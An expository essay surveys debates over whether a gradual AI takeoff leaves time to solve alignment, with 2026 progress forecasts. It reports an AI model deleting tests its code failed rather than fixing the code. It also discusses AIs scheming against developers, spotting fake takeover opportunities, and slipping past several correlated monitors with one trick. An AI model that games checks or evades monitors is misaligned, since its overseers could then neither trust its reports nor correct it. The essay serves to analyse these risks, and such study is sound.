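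Adversarial testing has also become routine. Anthropic offers rewards to people who can get past the classifiers that guard against help with biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in 2026 it built an automated system to attempt the same thing and compared the results. Anthropic has obvious commercial and legal reasons to do this testing, since it protects against customers who misuse the product.

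Debate has done less well. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent it, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in June 2026 according to his interviewer, Reed, that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange falls apart after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. He believes companies have trained models against their own critiques for some time, which resembles a one-turn debate, though he hasn't worked at one recently enough to be certain.

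Irving also described an older problem that longer debates would not solve. At OpenAI, the researcher Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and he expects the same problem in any method that relies on AI to explain its work to a weaker judge.

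Irving thinks the leading companies all have roughly the same plan: to train a good character into the model, have models help supervise one another, and monitor them closely. He believes this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. He sees theory as the main gap. The companies do hardly any mathematical work on whether their methods would still succeed with much stronger systems, because decades of experience have taught them that experiments pay off. Irving has co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, partly to do this work. His account fits Shlegeris's doubt about whether developers would push these methods to their limits. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one exception, a collection of transcripts designed to expose the blind spots of AI monitors.

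### Who did the work

Industry's researchers and the x-risk community overlap heavily, at least at Anthropic, though the post treats them as separate groups. Jan Leike, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests alignment methods, helped write *Teaching Claude Why*. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about a dozen safety teams at the company. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British institute.

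Outsiders also work with these teams on current systems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a study of why training makes some traits more common, has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, including Shlegeris. Redwood and the evaluation group METR also published an independent assessment of the Hugging Face attack. Wilson (2026) cites the assessment in *What I learned from cheating clankers*.

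This makes Shlegeris's prediction about IDA harder to test. Developers use IDA's core idea, but many of the people who set this up had known Christiano's work for years, and some had worked with him. Nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without these people. Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, but the last-place model came from Google DeepMind, which also employs well-known safety researchers.

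It also changes what "by default" means for someone choosing a project today. If Anthropic already has a dozen safety teams, one more researcher there may add little, even on a very important problem. Irving draws this conclusion and thinks many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments and nonprofits, since their employers would partly make up for the loss. He adds that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

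## Whether a gradual takeoff gives enough time and warning

Even if people notice early failures and companies fix many of them, the companies may not fix the rest in time. Several of Shlegeris's critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that takeoff will be gradual, but argue that this doesn't change the strategy much.

### Calendar time

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a comment on the 2022 post. He thought simply trying to solve the technical problem, the attitude Shlegeris associated with a fast takeoff, would be extremely valuable even for someone certain of a slow one.

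If takeoff lasts N years and safety research takes N + 1, the research finishes too late even when N is large. Byrnes expected the objection that nearly all the researchers will arrive during takeoff, so work done beforehand will matter little. Like Christiano, he answered that extra people can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a problem includes a chain of experiments that takes five years however many people work on it. A four-year takeoff is then too short, even if industry supplies ten thousand researchers, but a small group that started the chain two years before takeoff could finish in time.

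Some questions also have to be answered early. Developers can favour a safer path to AGI only if somebody knows long beforehand which path that is. Byrnes imagined a proof that no AGI built with methods like today's could be safe, which would leave a global ban as the only way forward. It would be much better to have that proof in 2022 than in 2027, however gradual the takeoff.

Persuasion also takes time, because everyone with a supercomputer has to understand and apply the safety measures. Scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Another commenter said that concern about bias in machine learning had become close to a consensus in only about five years. Byrnes said that people in universities and technology companies had already felt good about fighting bias. He also wanted AI safety to go beyond consensus and become like bridge safety, with established practices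 that the law requires and everyone follows, and he didn't think the work on bias had got that far.

Much of this fits Shlegeris's advice to look for what industry will neglect, since a company that notices a problem late will start the slow parts late. But it makes forecasting industry's behaviour less important. If a problem takes ten years to solve and nobody else will start on it for another eight, it hardly matters how many people they then hire.

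### A few years with human-level AI

The argument resumed in 2025 under *The Problem*, a MIRI essay which says that AI far outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. Greenblatt objected that this was false of chess, Go, essay writing and programming, among other things. A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was hyperbole. Go programs had taken about eight years to get from playing passably to beating everyone, and chess programs about forty. The defender suggested saying instead that within a handful of years, people usually can't compete.

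Shlegeris replied that this change would substantially complicate the argument that AIs will take over. If AIs roughly as good as people at programming and AI research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, superintelligence will arrive in a world very different from today's, where the danger is far more obvious. Researchers will be able to study when AIs start to plot against their developers and which remedies work. They can also have these AIs do alignment research, or give them jobs that nobody would trust to a superintelligence. The human-level AIs may themselves be dangerous, but he thought people could probably control them. Asked whether a three-year window would change the conclusion, he said it made takeover look about a third as likely. He still put the overall risk at about 35%.

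Greenblatt estimated how much research could be done in such a window. He imagined a company whose AIs outperform the best human experts at research and are aligned well enough to try hard even on work that nobody can easily check. The company might get three million years of AI labour per calendar year, with each copy working fifty times as fast as a person. If a fifth of that labour went to alignment, the AIs would do as much research in two months as ten thousand top experts could do in about eight years, and as much in six months as those experts could do in 25 years. He warned that the error bars were very wide.

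If he is roughly right, this partly answers Byrnes, because the AIs think faster as well as being more numerous. Five years of pure reasoning would take about five weeks. Experiments that need large training runs would speed up much less, and persuading governments and company boards might not get any faster.

The calculation also assumes that the AIs are already aligned, and a MIRI employee who had worked on the essay complained that this begged the question. Greenblatt agreed that developers could fail to align the AIs. He estimated around a 40% chance that AIs at this level would secretly scheme against their developers by default.

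The same employee didn't expect the distinction between fast and slow takeoff to affect what people should do. The employee thought that nobody could predict the shape of the window with much confidence, that the hopeful plans for using it would probably fail together, and that a moratorium on development would help in the most scenarios. Shlegeris replied that someone who fears an invasion of the United States may recommend a larger army whichever coast the enemy attacks, but still shouldn't describe an attack on the East Coast if it could equally come in the west. The employee thought the situation was more like shouting about an invasion to people who don't know any geography.

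The employee may be right in the case of a campaign to halt AI development. But for a researcher choosing a project, experiments on human-level AIs are worth preparing only if there will be time to run them. Shlegeris wrote the 2022 post for people making that kind of choice.

### Yudkowsky's dragons

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and argued that gradual progress does not remove the central difficulty. He compared AI to a dragon growing in a city. While it is small, its keepers can make mistakes and learn from them. Once it can defeat the army and burn the city, everything they learned has to work the first time, in conditions they could never test. He said it makes no difference whether the dragon matures in a decade or a day, or whether there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

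Shlegeris agreed that nobody could avoid all the risk. But he said the analogy gave no reason to think the lessons would *probably* fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether they fail depends on which features of the situation change. He then distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win.

If AIs start plotting well before they could win, developers can catch weak plotters and test remedies. If they start well after, developers can for a time get help from AIs that are more capable than themselves but aren't plotting. The worst case is that AIs start plotting just as they become able to win, but Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect this. For example, individual people are clever enough to plot, but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity. He didn't consider these arguments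 very robust. He also noted that if progress is extremely fast, AIs will reach the capability levels needed to plot and to win at nearly the same time, even if those levels are far apart. So takeoff speed affects how useful his answer is, even though it is irrelevant in Yudkowsky's analogy.

Another participant pointed out that the first case has a weakness, because an advanced AI may know whether it has a genuine chance to take over. Testing it would be like testing a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one in orbit. Developers could build fake opportunities, but a superintelligence would probably recognize them. Shlegeris answered that developers could use them on weaker AIs and improve their methods that way. That helps only if the methods carry over to stronger AIs, which Yudkowsky doubts.

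Yudkowsky also illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. He imagined 24 things changing between the stage at which people survive an AI's failures and the stage at which they don't. Twelve of these appear earlier in some form, and people notice them. People foresee six more and deliberately reproduce them in experiments, but they miss the last six. Those six surprises cause one-third of their tested solutions to fail, which Yudkowsky concluded would be fatal.

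One commenter objected that having two-thirds of the solutions work should be plenty. If any one of several systems monitoring an AI for bad intentions raises the alarm, the developers can switch the AI off. The table gives the probability of safety with three safeguards that each have a two-thirds chance of working.

| Safeguards that must hold | If they fail independently | If they all hold or fail together |
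|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 67% |
| At least two | 74% | 67% |
| At least one | 96% | 67% |

Yudkowsky seems to have the first row in mind, because he describes separate problems that each need a solution. If six solutions were needed instead of three, all of them would work only about 9% of the time. The commenter had the last row in mind. That row's result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently, which is doubtful when the AI is trying to escape detection, since a trick that gets it past one monitor may get it past the others. The numbers are invented, so they can't show that either of them is right, but they do show that the one-third failure rate means little unless we know which safeguards could replace one another.

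Shlegeris also doubted that two dozen things would change at once, because machine learning doesn't normally have so many large discontinuities. Yudkowsky replied that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and no worldwide halt had followed. Shlegeris, who had not predicted that things would go well, answered that he was discussing what careful researchers could do if progress were gradual, and that real companies would probably be "wildly more reckless".

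Shlegeris named evidence that would worry him more. Researchers have found strange effects in language models, such as emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. If effects that strange appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and nobody could find them in weaker models even when they looked, he would start to expect another at each step. He thought researchers could have found most of the known effects much earlier. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have discovered is irrelevant if they don't discover it.

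### Whether the 2025 book needs a sudden jump

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the dispute to a wider audience in September 2025. Shlegeris recommended the book to general readers in his review, but he was not persuaded of its thesis and thought it left out crucial counterarguments. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, was more critical, arguing that a sudden jump in ability through self-improvement was central to the book's case.

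*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply on LessWrong, denies this. Yudkowsky does think such a jump is at least somewhat likely. But the book's fictional scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much, and they reach vast superintelligence only well after people have lost control. According to the reply, catastrophe is still the most likely outcome even if progress is relatively slow.

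The scenario answers Collier's charge on self-improvement, but a story can only show that catastrophe is possible in a gradual takeoff. Showing that it's likely would still require a reason to expect that lessons from weak AIs will fail on strong ones, and the dragon argument didn't settle whether they will.

Shlegeris has said that much of his disagreement with MIRI follows from this. Yudkowsky's view, as he understands it, is that humanity would be doomed even with a ten-year pause in which people could use AGI to work on aligning superintelligence, and Shlegeris disagrees. Another participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky would give humanity noticeably better odds with the pause but still bet against humanity, partly because he doesn't expect researchers to do the work that safe long-term control would need.

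### One spectrum or several dates

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, objects instead that "takeoff speed" bundles together separate questions. He thinks people would do better to give dates for particular milestones. In reply, someone defended the idea of a spectrum from smooth to sharp takeoffs.

Giving dates would have prevented some confusion. One person might expect AI to transform the economy for ten years and then go from AGI to superintelligence in a month. Another might expect little economic change before AGI, then three years until superintelligence. It isn't obvious which person expects the slower takeoff. The period before AGI matters most for Shlegeris's argument in the 2022 post, because it determines how many people in industry will have worked on AI's failures. The period between AGI and superintelligence matters more for his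 argument with Yudkowsky, because human-level AIs could help then. But dates don't show how abruptly AI changes between them, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn from one model before the next arrives.

### The pace in late 2026

Larsen's colleagues Lifland, Halstead and others (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By its arrival they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

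They changed their forecast because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

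The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nobody attributed that to AI agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's speed-up about a year later could be the same gain arriving late.

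A similar dispute concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that across 13 OpenAI models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. More data should help settle both disputes. Progress should slow again if the companies were working through a backlog, but stay fast or get faster if AI is increasingly doing the research.

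METR also measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years.

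Work inside companies may be harder than these tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. This counts against Greenblatt's hope that AIs will do conceptual alignment research, which depends on the same kind of judgement. For now, AI seems to speed up work on capabilities more easily than work on alignment.

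The economy has changed much less. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were spending so much on AI. At that rate, output takes about 16 years to double. This is consistent with both men's views. Christiano's test is whether world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, and it hasn't yet doubled in one. Yudkowsky, in the chat he and Christiano published, expected growth of about 5% right up to the end.

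Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a third reading in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. If they are right, society may have many years to adapt, and we should expect slow growth even while the models improve rapidly. Someone who thinks a company could automate its own research before the rest of the economy had changed much would find the same growth figures alarming.

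Shlegeris's looser definition fits 2026 better than Christiano's test. AI short of AGI is already a really big deal to governments and to the companies building it, and those companies employ many people to work on its failures. It is still unclear whether enough time remains for Byrnes's slow research, or for the experiments Shlegeris hopes to run on human-level AIs. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a takeoff that began gradually could leave little time at its most dangerous stage.

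Developers could lengthen that stage on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became much better at AI research.
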